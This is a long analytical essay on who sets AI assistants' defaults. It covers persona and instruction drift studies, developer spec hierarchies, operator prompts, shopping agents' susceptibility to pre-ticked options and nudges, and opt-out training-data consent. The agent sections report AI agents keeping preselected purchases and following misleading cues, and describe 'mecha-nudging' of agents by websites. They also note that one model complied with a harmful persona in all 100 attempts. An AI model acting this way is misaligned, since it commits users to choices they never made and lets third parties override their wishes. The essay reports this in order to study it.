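A software setting stays in place until someone changes it. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) tested whether an instruction about an AI's style also lasts through a long chat. They had a model write the user's side of 100 chats, each with 100 user messages, split equally between entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health. They fed these messages to GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash under three conditions: no instruction about style, a system prompt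 to be cold, formal and machinelike, and a system prompt to be sarcastic while still giving sound advice. This produced 90,000 replies.

An AI judge scored every reply from 1 to 7 on five traits. To measure coldness, the researchers used two of them, empathic language and human-likeness. A cold reply's distance from the default is

|score with the instruction − score without it|,

where both replies answer the same message, averaged over the two traits. For sarcasm they did the same with harm, negative emotion and inappropriate communication. The table compares the average distance in the first third of the chats with the distance late in the chats.

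| Model | Cold style | Share that survived | Sarcastic style | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.61 → 2.12 | 81% | 2.84 → 1.12 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.71 → 1.96 | 72% | 2.78 → 1.16 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.97 → 2.51 | 85% | 3.80 → 3.65 | 96% |

All three models drifted back towards their usual warmth. Sarcasm faded much more in GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, and hardly at all in Gemini.

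The gap between GPT-4o-mini's cold and default replies probably narrowed partly because the default replies became a little cooler. On a trend line from the first message to the last, the gap fell by 0.73, but the cold replies rose by an average of only 0.52 on the two traits.

The cold style faded most in chats where a user might seem to need sympathy. The distance fell by 1.29 in mental health and 0.92 in medicine, compared with about 0.6 in finance and entertainment. Training may push models towards warmth on these subjects, or the model may be responding to the distress in the messages.

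Reani and colleagues call the erosion of the cold style "affective default lock-in", a strong name given that between 72 and 85 percent of the coldness survived. They separately tested hard limits with a deliberately harmful persona. GPT-4o-mini refused or overrode it in all 100 attempts, and DeepSeek-V3 returned blocks or errors in all 100, but Gemini complied every time.

### How far to trust the cold-assistant result

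The scripted users never reacted to the replies. A real person who wanted a cold assistant could type "drop the sympathy" at the first sign of warmth, and would probably get the cold style back.

The judge was DeepSeek-V3, which had also written the scripts and was one of the models under test. Its scores for empathic language closely matched five people's ratings, with a correlation of 0.97. For human-likeness, which half of the coldness measure depends on, the correlation was only 0.54 and the average error was 2 points on a 7-point scale.

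A bigger worry is that the experiment used a sliding window, so the model received only the recent part of a conversation once it grew long. Reani and colleagues don't report the size of the window or whether the original instruction always stayed inside it. If the instruction dropped out, the result shows how a model behaves without the instruction rather than how well it keeps following it. Gemini's steady sarcasm doesn't prove that the instruction stayed in the window, because a model can also keep up a style by imitating its own recent replies.

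All three models were small or already old when the experiment ran in April 2026. But each system prompt included three sample dialogues, which is more than most people would put in their custom instructions, so an ordinary user's request for a cooler manner could fade faster.

### Newer models

Recent models seem to keep simple rules well. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models one standing rule per chat, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, then asked questions that invited longer answers. At the third turn, 90.9 percent of replies both answered the question and kept the rule, and at the twelfth, 90.0 percent did. In a longer test of six of the models, 90.3 percent of replies still complied at turn 50. The seventh model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an overall success rate of only 62.4 percent in the main test.

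In 89 percent of the failures, the model could still state the rule correctly when the researchers asked. A user who asks an assistant whether it remembers their instructions could therefore be falsely reassured.

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, got worse results from eleven models, nearly all open-weight models that anyone can download. They collected rules people had given in real chats and kept only those that models mostly break unless told to follow them, so breaking one usually meant returning to the default. Over 50 turns, accuracy on a single rule fell by an average of 26 percent, and by up to 12 percent in the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. With three rules from the start, the average fall was 38 percent. Replacing an old rule with a new one brought accuracy back to its initial level, at least for a few turns.

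A character seems harder to sustain than a format. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models play a student with ADHD telling a friend about school. Over 28 turns, the average symptom score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 out of a possible 54. Repeating the full description three times during the conversation left it at 13.2. The best remedy was a second model that pointed out which behaviours had faded, but the score still fell to 18.9. Playing a student with symptoms is an odder task than being blunt, and a chat about one school day may run out of chances to show them. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that newer models no longer drift.

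The effect of a user's instruction doesn't necessarily fade completely. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off in its experiments and that reminders reduced it. But reminders take repeated effort from the user, while a switch in a settings menu only has to be set once.

Drift can also lead away from the default. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, asked 23 models personal questions at various points in a long coding session and found that 17 had moved noticeably away from their usual assistant manner. One model said it had no preferences after meaningless filler text, but named Python as its favourite programming language after hours of coding. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models drifted little from their default persona in simulated coding and writing chats, but a good deal in conversations about emotional problems or AI self-awareness.

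The content of a long chat may outweigh both the user's instruction and the company's training. Someone who discusses quitting a job for two hours could end up with an assistant that is less blunt than they asked for and less balanced than its developer intended. That is a problem for users, but it doesn't make defaults hold better than user instructions.

### An audit of custom instructions

Most of these experiments used rules or characters that researchers had devised. *Offscript* (Clark, Bai and Mitra, 2025) instead used instructions that people had shared on Reddit, keeping the 65 of 115 that concerned how a model should find or present information. GPT-5 Chat received each one as a system prompt, and GPT-5 Mini then chatted with GPT-5 Chat and looked for violations.

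The auditing model flagged at least one chat for 55 of the 65 instructions. Two human experts then reviewed the flagged chats. Both saw a violation in 22.2 percent of them, and at least one did in 48.1 percent. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.38, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

These figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the auditor was trying to provoke failures and the experts saw only the chats it had flagged. In one case, a model instructed to use Australian spellings used American ones when the auditor asked for them. GPT-5 Chat had a standing instruction to keep answers short but wrote three paragraphs when the auditor asked for three, which is probably what most users would want.

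The more convincing failures involved complicated instructions. One Reddit user wanted short answers to questions in parentheses and full answers to all others, but the model sometimes answered both in full. People who put the most work into customizing an assistant may therefore see it revert to its usual behaviour most often.

### How far a default reaches

Fading matters less than it might seem if few people set a preference to begin with. Let *s* be the share of a preference's effect on some trait that survives, with *u* again the uptake. If everyone uses the assistant equally, the default accounts for

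1 − *us*

of its behaviour on that trait, leaving aside requests made in chat. With an uptake of 20 percent, the rate from the paid survey panel, and GPT-4o-mini's survival rate of 81 percent (2.12 ÷ 2.61), the default's share is 1 − 0.2 × 0.81, or about 84 percent. Without any fading it would be 80 percent.

| Users who set a preference | No fading | 81% survives | 42% survives |
|---|---|---|---|
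| 3% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| 20% | 80% | 84% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 59% | 79% |

If 20 percent of people customize their assistants, moderate fading of their instructions during a chat raises the default's share by only 4 percentage points, to 84 percent. Fading would matter more if many more people customized. The 84 percent figure is on the high side because the 81 percent survival rate comes from late in a 100-message chat. Most chats are shorter, and custom instructions apply afresh in each new one.

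### Which reasons hold up

The best-supported claims are that models have a great many unlisted defaults and that people act on AI recommendations. There is also fairly good evidence that people overlook a slant in writing assistance. They could plausibly be just as likely to overlook a missing objection in personal advice, but these experiments didn't test that.

Newer models have probably weakened the argument that instructions fade, at least for simple formatting rules. Fading remains a reasonable concern for tone and character, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were among the models that drifted, and for people who write elaborate instructions.

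None of these studies directly compares an AI default with an ordinary software setting. A company could make that comparison by giving randomly chosen users a switch for blunter answers, giving others only the usual text field, and checking after three months what share of each group was getting blunt answers. If the share were much higher in the group with the switch, the lack of a switch would be a large part of why people keep the default.

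## Who sets the default a user meets

Microsoft alone set Word's defaults, though partly by accident, whereas an AI assistant's defaults often come from several companies. The developer trains the model, and an operator may add hidden instructions. If the assistant also carries out tasks online, it encounters options preselected on other firms' websites. The user often can't tell who chose which part of the combined result.

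### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. The table follows the 27 October 2025 version, in which OpenAI calls operators "developers".

| Level | Who writes the rules | Who can override them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody | No language that fosters isolation or emotional reliance |
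| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or in hidden messages | Only OpenAI | Rules that depend on the product or the user's age |
| Developer | Operators, plus some defaults from OpenAI | Operators and OpenAI | A shop's instruction to discuss only its own products |
| User | Users, plus some defaults from OpenAI | Users and operators, if they say so explicitly | Objectivity |
| Guideline | OpenAI | Users and operators, even by implication | Tone |

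Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should collect every instruction that might apply before it answers, including the Spec's own defaults. It then discards any that conflict with a higher-level instruction or that a later message at the same level has replaced, and follows the rest. If two root rules conflict, it should do nothing. OpenAI prefers to put rules at the guideline level where it can, to avoid being paternalistic.

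On 12 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company moved its fixed rules above its own system messages, which had previously had the same authority. At least on paper, OpenAI can no longer lift one of these root rules for a single product by sending the model a message, and would have to rewrite the Model Spec. Under the root rule on emotional reliance, which dates from October 2025, the operator of a companion app can't legitimately instruct the model to make lonely users depend on it.

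OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025. It revised the document again on 18 August 2026, mainly to address teenagers' relationships with the assistant and false premises in questions. It mentions no change to the order of authority in its notes on either update.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. The 2023 version was a list of principles from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The new one has a few "hard constraints", one of which is never to give meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). For most other behaviour, Anthropic explains its reasons and relies on the model's judgement. The company accepts that fixed rules are more predictable and easier to test, but thinks they can work badly in situations nobody foresaw.

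The constitution also ranks the parties, though less strictly than OpenAI does. Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then operators, then users. It should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a reasonable employer. This means following unusual instructions without an explanation if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. Operators can change or restrict Claude's defaults, and can expand or limit users' ability to change them. Claude should scrutinize requests to loosen a default more closely than requests to be more careful.

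Operators can limit what Claude does for users but shouldn't be able to make it work against them. Users keep some protections whatever the operator wants. Claude should tell people what it can't help them with, so that they can look elsewhere, and point them to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk. It should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany praises Anthropic for its openness, even about the uncomfortable point that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over those of users and operators. However, that ranking mostly concerns whose instructions Claude should trust rather than whose interests its advice should serve.

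In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic doesn't specify who has to approve changes to the constitution. OpenAI says that any employee can propose a change to its Model Spec, and that a broad group from across the company approves the final text. Outsiders can send feedback but can't vote on the defaults of a product that more than a billion people use.

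### One medical question in three products

Suppose a patient, a nurse and a programmer each ask the same model how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day.

A patient using a consumer app gets a drug's maximum dose, a warning about liver disease and alcohol, and a suggestion to check with a pharmacist. A nurse uses a hospital's product, whose system prompt tells the model that its readers are clinicians and that it should leave out general safety caveats. The nurse gets the dose, with adjustments for body weight. A programmer using the developer interface (API) directly, with no system prompt, gets whatever caveats the model's training produces without the app's or the hospital's instructions.

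None of the three chose how cautious the answer should be. The patient gets the default the developer tuned for the public, the nurse gets the operator's default, and the programmer gets the default the model learned in training.

Under OpenAI's scheme, who may remove the caveat depends on the level at which the company puts it:

- At root level, even the hospital would have to keep it.
- At developer level, the hospital could drop it, but a patient using the consumer app could not.
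- At user level, the patient could drop it too, by asking explicitly.
- At guideline level, the nurse's phrasing might be enough, without any instruction from the hospital.

Suppose the nurse is new to the ward and asks the model to include the warnings. The model can add them if the hospital only meant to set a starting point, but not if the hospital has forbidden them, because its instruction outranks the nurse's. Claude's constitution would generally produce the same result, but if the nurse's message suggested that someone had taken an overdose, Claude should give basic safety information anyway. The constitution also allows Claude to discuss maximum doses more freely when it has good evidence that it is talking to a doctor, while remembering that people can pretend to be one. A hospital's system prompt is better evidence that the user is a doctor than a stranger's claim in a consumer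 app.

A programmer experimenting with a model through the API is both operator and user, and OpenAI notes that the model can't determine whether someone else will read its answer. If the programmer turns the experiment into a symptom checker without adding a system prompt, thousands of patients could get a level of caution that nobody chose for them.

They would also lose some of the promises OpenAI makes for ChatGPT and its other consumer products, which are to give people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and to be open about significant changes in how its models behave. OpenAI encourages operators, and the administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions, to do the same but doesn't require it.

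### Whether operators restore variety

One response to the worry about uniform defaults is that operators change them to suit their products. A hospital, a bank and a homework app need different behaviour, so a single model can have thousands of defaults. OpenAI gives operators a lot of freedom partly because it expects businesses that restrict users too much to lose them to competitors. This is plausible for a recipe app but much less so for a hospital's software, because the nurse using it didn't choose it and can't see its instructions.

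The opposing argument is that most operators change only the settings their business needs changed and keep the developer's defaults for the rest. One decision at OpenAI or Anthropic then applies across products whose users may not know which model they are using.

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many operators change a model's default style, so it is unclear how often users meet the developer's version. But OpenAI's release notes show how a developer's choice can spread to other companies' products. In February 2026 the company gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more measured tone, and in May it made GPT-5.5 Instant less prone to long answers full of bullet points. Both changes applied to the API as well as to ChatGPT. If a business had built a product on one of these models without giving instructions about tone or layout, the product's style would have changed without the business doing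 anything.

Other changes affect only one product. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI changed a system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational, which presumably affected ChatGPT but not other companies' products. When it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, it did not change the API, so operators could still offer the old model's defaults after ChatGPT users had lost them. This supports the case for variety.

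Whether the developer or the operator sets the default probably depends on the behaviour. In an invented example, 100 equally popular products run on the same model. Sixty operators specify how long answers should be, and five specify how readily the model should disagree with people. Two users of randomly chosen products would both get the developer's default length 16 percent of the time (0.4²), but its default readiness to disagree 90 percent of the time (0.95²). If the developer made the model more agreeable, 95 products would change at once. Real operators have more reason to think about length, which affects their costs and the look of their pages, than about whether the model flatters people.

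Operators can also change defaults without meaning to. In Parikh's test, asking for answers in a format that software can read changed about half of the models' habitual one-word answers.

### Instructions that users cannot see

OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about the messages that it and operators send to the model. Operators may not see OpenAI's system messages either, so even the hospital might not know everything that shapes its product.

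In the co-writing experiments, a hidden instruction in the system prompt to favour one side shifted users' opinions, and few of them noticed. Researchers deliberately wrote those instructions to be one-sided, so the results don't show how ordinary operators use system prompts.

A protection may also exist in one product and be missing from another. Every operator gets it by default if the developer trains it into the model, but only the users of the developer's own app get it if the developer puts it in that app's instructions.

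Suppose a model's developer gives its own chat app a hidden instruction to refer people who ask how to vote to an official election website. If a local newspaper builds a voting guide on the same model, the guide won't get that instruction automatically, and readers will have no way to tell that it's missing.

A fix can also be limited to one product. If a new model often failed to mention that a missing file had blocked its work, the developer might correct this with an instruction in its own coding tool. Operators who used the model in other tools would have to learn of the problem and write a similar instruction themselves.

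A model's name does not reliably indicate its defaults. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the company gave ChatGPT a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 August 2026, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version under the same name.

Even when users change a setting, the developer controls what it does. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking after observing that users preferred faster answers. It also accidentally shortened the "Extended" option and didn't restore it until 4 February. Until then, users who had chosen longer thinking got less of it than before, without having changed their setting.

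### When the assistant does the choosing

An assistant that shops for its user meets defaults that neither its developer nor its operator set. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) describes how Google, in May 2026, introduced Universal Cart, a shopping hub for AI agents, and updated a protocol that lets agents complete purchases on their own. If an agent books a flight on an airline's website where the box for travel insurance is already ticked, the user never sees that box.

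OpenAI's rules give text on a website no authority by default, so an airline's website can't simply order a user's agent to buy insurance. But a pre-ticked insurance box takes effect without an order if the agent does nothing, just as it would with a person. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) argues that delegating to an agent is safe only if outside influences don't easily sway it from what the user wants.

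Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, tested this with a game that people had already played. The player chooses between baskets of hidden prizes and pays points to look inside. In some rounds the game offers one basket as the default, which the player can accept or decline. Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, reports that people ended up with the default about 88 percent of the time, while several of the fourteen models took it 99 to 100 percent of the time.

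Accepting the default was often sensible, though. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version with eight older models, the default was the basket with the most prizes, and taking it immediately saved the cost of looking. Offering a default raised people's average score from 161 points to 175 and GPT-4o Mini's from 143 to 180. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro ended up with the default about as often as people did, though Gemini declined it at first and then frequently chose the same basket.

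The models' response to bad cues is more worrying. The researchers sometimes made it cheaper to look at one type of prize. When this cue was misleading, people followed it 57 percent of the time, while most models followed it 83 to 100 percent of the time. Models that reasoned more behaved more like people, but Dolan reports an estimate that running agents this way could cost 30 to 100 times as much.

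*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated online grocery, which is closer to a real shop than a grid of prizes is. The researchers tested 3,600 agents running on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each agent bought six items for a dinner with friends, choosing between two products for each. The researchers varied which product the shop favoured, so that an agent unaffected by the shop's design would pick the favoured one half the time.

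When the shop preselected a product, agents kept it 92 percent of the time with reasoning turned off and 86 percent of the time with reasoning set to high. If each choice were independent, the shop would determine all six products in the basket in 61 percent of visits without reasoning (0.92⁶) and in 40 percent with high reasoning (0.86⁶). The real figures are probably higher, because an agent that keeps one default is more likely to keep the next.

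The effect of reasoning varied widely between models. It reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate from 84 to 48 percent, so the preselection no longer visibly affected its choices, but it generally helped smaller models less. Reasoning slightly increased how often agents picked a product that the shop labelled as having the most satisfied customers, from 96 to 98 percent.

Halimeh and colleagues found the agents more responsive to defaults than the people in the original experiment. But the instructions told the agents to pick their "preferred product" without mentioning price, diet or taste. A model with no reason to favour either brand of pasta may as well keep the one already in the basket. As with people, defaults should matter less when the agent has a clear preference to follow, such as a user's request for "the cheapest, and no extras". The experiment doesn't show how often an agent would leave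 the wrong box ticked after such a request.

### How far the wording changes the result

Small changes in how a page describes a default can make a big difference. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, had seven models play two games with numbers from 0 to 30. In one, the model decided how much to take from a shared resource. In the other, it decided how much to pay into a shared fund. The prompt filled in a number and described it in one of four ways. The researchers measured

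pull = *P*(number, when it is the default) − *P*(number, with no default),

where *P* is the probability that the model gives that number. A pull of 0.5 means that the default made the number 50 percentage points more likely.

| How the prompt described the number | Average pull, shared resource | Average pull, shared fund |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected, but changeable | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Pre-filled; keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
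| Shown by default; select whatever you prefer | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Suggested by the system | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Stressing the model's freedom to choose weakened the default's effect in both games, while calling the number a suggestion strengthened it only in the first. One of the defaults in the first game was 26, an answer that no reasonable strategy leads to. GPT-5.4 had a 27 percent chance of answering 26 with the wording that stressed its freedom and an 88 percent chance with the wording that called the number a suggestion, although the two sentences mean almost the same thing. Llama 3.3 almost never answered 26, but it followed defaults more than most models did in the second game.

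A company therefore can't certify a model as resistant to defaults by testing it with one sentence. The study covered only one decision, with reasoning turned off, and left out Claude because the method needs access to a model's probabilities. More reasoning might reduce the differences between wordings, as it reduced the effect of preselection in the grocery experiment.

Websites that describe their own default settings have an interest in whether AI agents accept them. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh use the term "mecha-nudging" for changes to a page that influence AI agents without making the page materially worse for people. A shop could test several descriptions of the same ticked box, use the one that agents follow most often, and get few complaints from human customers.

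Operators can partly control how much other firms' defaults influence their users, because they choose how much reasoning an agent does. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that operators log what agents pick and check important actions against the task before carrying them out, and that websites mark preselected options in a form agents can recognise. Marking the options depends on the cooperation of the firms that benefit from them. An agent could more easily list every preselected option it had kept and ask about the ones that cost money. This would fit OpenAI's principles for agents, under which the model should stay within what the user has agreed to, including on cost, and disclose actions that can't be undone.

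## Whether keeping a default means consent: chats as training data

An agent that leaves a travel-insurance box ticked commits its user to a purchase the user never saw. People whose chats help train AI models are usually in a better position, because most assistants have a setting they could have turned off. The use of chats for training is also the best-documented default in AI, so it is a good case for asking whether people who keep a default have agreed to it.

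### Anthropic's change of terms

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compared the privacy policies of six American developers. They found that until September 2025, Anthropic trained on a person's chats with Claude only if that person had "explicitly opted in".

On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced new terms for its consumer plans, Free, Pro and Max. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes the change as giving users a choice, and says that sharing chats will help the company detect harmful content without flagging harmless conversations and help future models get better at coding, analysis and reasoning. The terms covered only chats that people started or resumed after accepting them, and Anthropic would not use deleted chats in future training. Customers on business, government and education plans kept their old terms,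 as did companies using the API.

New users would choose during signup, and existing users got a pop-up. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes a large black "Accept" button, a faint "Not now", and a small training switch that was already on, next to wording that began "You can help". A dark pattern is an interface that manipulates people into a decision, and the article argues that this one could not produce valid consent under European law. Anyone who accepted with the switch on also let Anthropic keep their chats for five years, while the limit stayed at 30 days for everyone else.

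Users at first had until 28 September to respond, but Anthropic later moved the date to 8 October, according to its change log, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After that, users had to make a selection to keep using Claude. This differed slightly from an ordinary opt-out, because a person who kept ignoring the pop-up would have lost access to Claude and contributed no new chats. Consent is doubtful for people who pressed "Accept" to get back to what they were doing, because with one click they agreed to both the new terms and the position of a switch they may not have noticed.

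Anthropic did at least ask every existing user, whereas OpenAI, as The Decoder points out, had quietly trained on chats by default from the start. But Anthropic could easily have learned more from the same pop-up by leaving the switch unset and making "Accept" work only after the user picked a position. The pop-up would then have resembled the pension form that employees had to return, and each answer would have shown an active choice.

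In Europe, the companies don't rely only on consent. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that Anthropic cited a separate legal ground, its "legitimate interest" in AI having a positive effect on society. Anthropic revised its privacy policy again in July 2026 and kept the training choice.

### Defaults in late 2026

After Anthropic switched, all six developers that King and colleagues examined (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. More recent documents from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft show little change.

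OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* confirms that sharing is on by default for the Free plan and the paid Plus and Pro plans. A user can stop sharing new conversations by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" in Settings, under Data Controls, but this doesn't affect earlier ones.

Google's "Keep activity" setting controls training along with other functions. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, found that the setting, which then had an earlier name, was on by default for adults. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), turning it off keeps future chats out of training but also disconnects Gemini from Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Google Docs, and from the feature that carries out tasks in a remote browser.

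Microsoft trains AI models on conversations with its Copilot assistant unless the user opts out. Users who opt out can keep personalization on, but Microsoft may still use their conversations for advertising and general product improvement. When Microsoft first announced this training in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, it excluded the European Economic Area until further notice.

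| Company | Consumers' chats by default | What happens if the user refuses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Used for training | New chats stay out, except those the user rates |
| Google | Text used for training; audio and video only if the user agrees | Some connected apps and tasks stop working |
| Microsoft | Used for training | Personalization can stay on; other uses continue |
| Anthropic | Used for training if the user accepts with the switch on | Retention is 30 days instead of five years |
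| Meta (May 2025) | Used for training | King and colleagues found no clear way to refuse |

Business customers get the opposite default. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company doesn't train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or the API unless the organization opts in. The simplest explanation is that businesses have lawyers and would otherwise switch to a competitor. Businesses also hold confidential information about their clients, but an individual who pastes in a friend's message or a medical letter is in a fairly similar position.

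Google asks people before it uses recordings from Gemini Live, its voice and video mode, to improve its services, but a transcript of the same conversation goes into training under the "Keep activity" setting. In Europe, Google cites consent as its legal basis for using the recordings and legitimate interests for using the chats, so its legal argument for using text doesn't depend on users having agreed.

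### How many people know, and how many act

No developer seems to have published the share of its users who refuse to let their chats be used for training. It would be especially useful for Anthropic to publish how many users had opted in under its old rule and how many left the switch on under the new one. Without such figures, the evidence comes from surveys and one small laboratory study.

In the summer of 2024, Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 British adults and surveyed 906 who used a chatbot at least weekly (*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 2025). Only 36 percent knew companies could train on their chats. Fourteen percent knew they could opt out, and 77 percent were unsure whether they could. So at least three in five of those who knew about the training did not know they could refuse it.

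These figures limit how many people can have kept the default knowingly. If *k* is the share of users who know they can opt out and *o* is the share who have done so, then among the users who still have the default, the share who know they have a choice is

(*k* − *o*) / (1 − *o*).

With *k* at 14.1 percent, this is about one in seven even if nobody had opted out, and just under one in ten if 5 percent had.

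Awareness may have improved since then, partly because of Anthropic's pop-up and the press coverage of it. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 American adults in June 2026 found that 53 percent did not know or weren't sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default, compared with 64 percent in the British survey who either didn't know about the training or believed it didn't happen. But only the British survey was limited to regular users, and people tend to say yes when a survey asks whether they already knew a fact. DuckDuckGo also sells a private chatbot and benefits from alarming results. Its published findings don't include how many people knew they could opt out.

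People can know about the switch and still not use it. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026), 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support at least monthly each assessed four of nine privacy controls. Of those shown the training opt-out, 14 percent (about 22 people) had used it in such conversations, while 46 percent of those shown the option to delete a conversation had used that option.

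This gap makes it hard to attribute the low opt-out figure to people not caring about privacy. Part of the gap probably exists because a person turns training off once but may delete chats every week. The delete button is also easier to find and understand.

*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) comes closest to showing what happens when people can see the training setting. Ten computer science students did ordinary tasks, such as drafting emails and searching a lease, in a copy of ChatGPT's interface. The researchers had planted names, addresses and social security numbers in the materials, and did not tell the students that the study was about privacy. In the first session, nobody looked for the training or memory settings, although both were behind the profile icon, as in the real product.

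In the second session, a panel with shortcuts to the two settings appeared whenever a student tried to send something sensitive. Eight of the ten students explored the settings, five used at least one, and four opted out of training. The sample is far too small for a percentage, and the panel's warning about sensitive information presumably pushed students towards refusing. The data also belonged to invented people. Still, these were future programmers, most of whom used ChatGPT daily, and even they didn't look for the training setting without being prompted.

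### When inaction counts as agreement

Suppose that everyone who is happy to share their chats leaves the switch on. How much a company can learn from an untouched switch then depends on how often people who object turn it off. If *g* is the share of users who don't object and *a* is the chance that an objector has opted out, the share of people with the switch on who don't object is

*g* / (*g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *a*)).

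In the DuckDuckGo survey, 58 percent of people were uncomfortable with companies training on their conversations. Counting all of them as objectors gives a *g* of 42 percent.

| Chance that an objector opts out | Share of those with the switch on who don't object |
|---|---|
| 0% | 42% |
| 14% | 46% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 90% | 88% |

The 14 percent row favors the companies, because it assumes that every objector who knew about the opt-out in 2024 had used it. Even so, an untouched switch raises the estimate by only 4 percentage points. People can be uncomfortable with the training without objecting to it, so *g* may well be higher. If only half of the uncomfortable people object, *g* is 71 percent, and the same calculation raises it to 74 percent. The training may be more popular than DuckDuckGo suggests, but the number of people who leave the switch on is hardly evidence either way.

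Inaction is good evidence of agreement only if people who object are likely to act. They need to know that they have a choice, understand what they are choosing, and be able to refuse without much trouble or loss. The surveys suggest that most people did not know they had a choice.

Even people looking at the control may not understand what it does. Some of Kwesi and colleagues' participants didn't know whether their chats would train only their own chatbot or everyone's. Others couldn't see how a company could use their words without identifying them. Reading the policies doesn't help much, since King and colleagues needed at least six documents to work out what OpenAI does with chats. Anyone who read Anthropic's pop-up knew about the setting, but they could still read "You can help" and accept without a clear idea of what happens to a conversation over the next five years.

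The effort needed to opt out varies considerably. OpenAI's switch takes less than a minute for someone who knows where it is. At Google, a person who leaves "Keep activity" on may do so only because they want Gemini to read their email, so their choice is poor evidence of what they think about training. OpenAI used to tie training to chat history similarly, but Mireshghallah and Li report that it separated the two in 2024. Opting out late is also less effective than opting out early, because it doesn't remove old chats from models already trained on them.

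Some people meet all of these conditions and still leave the switch on. One student in Nezhad and colleagues' study said "I would opt out of this", then read a description that matched ChatGPT's own and decided to keep sharing. Another had already removed the sensitive details and didn't mind sharing. Both students agreed, in any ordinary sense of the word, although the first might have decided differently after reading a description written by someone other than the company.

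Other people understand but have given up, so their inaction isn't agreement either. About one in six of Kwesi and colleagues' participants thought that no control could protect them. One compared using such controls to deleting a Facebook account, which doesn't make Facebook delete its copy. In *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025) found the same resignation in posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum. Other users there adjusted their settings or put convenience first.

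Even pressing a button doesn't always show agreement. If a user who has opted out of training rates an answer thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. When a Gemini user with "Keep activity" off sends feedback, Google can use up to the last 24 hours of chats. Mireshghallah and Li consider this deceptive because a quick rating overrides a deliberate refusal. The companies disclose the practice, and they can't learn much from a rating without seeing what the person rated. But someone rating an answer is probably thinking about the answer, and a line beside the button saying "this shares the whole chat" would make the rating much better evidence of consent.

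Users also can't consent on behalf of the other people they mention in a chat. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may describe a boss's drinking or a colleague's divorce, and neither the boss nor the colleague has a setting to change. One student in the laboratory study admitted being more careful with her own contact details than with other people's, "which is not good". King and colleagues note that children can't legally consent. Microsoft excludes signed-in users under 18 from training, while OpenAI lets a parent manage the setting on a linked teenager's account.

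### Would asking first yield too little data?

Companies reply that training on chats makes the models better for everybody. OpenAI says it improves accuracy, general capabilities and safety, and Anthropic gave similar reasons for its new terms. The argument for training by default is that few people would bother to agree if companies had to ask first, and those who did would be unusual.

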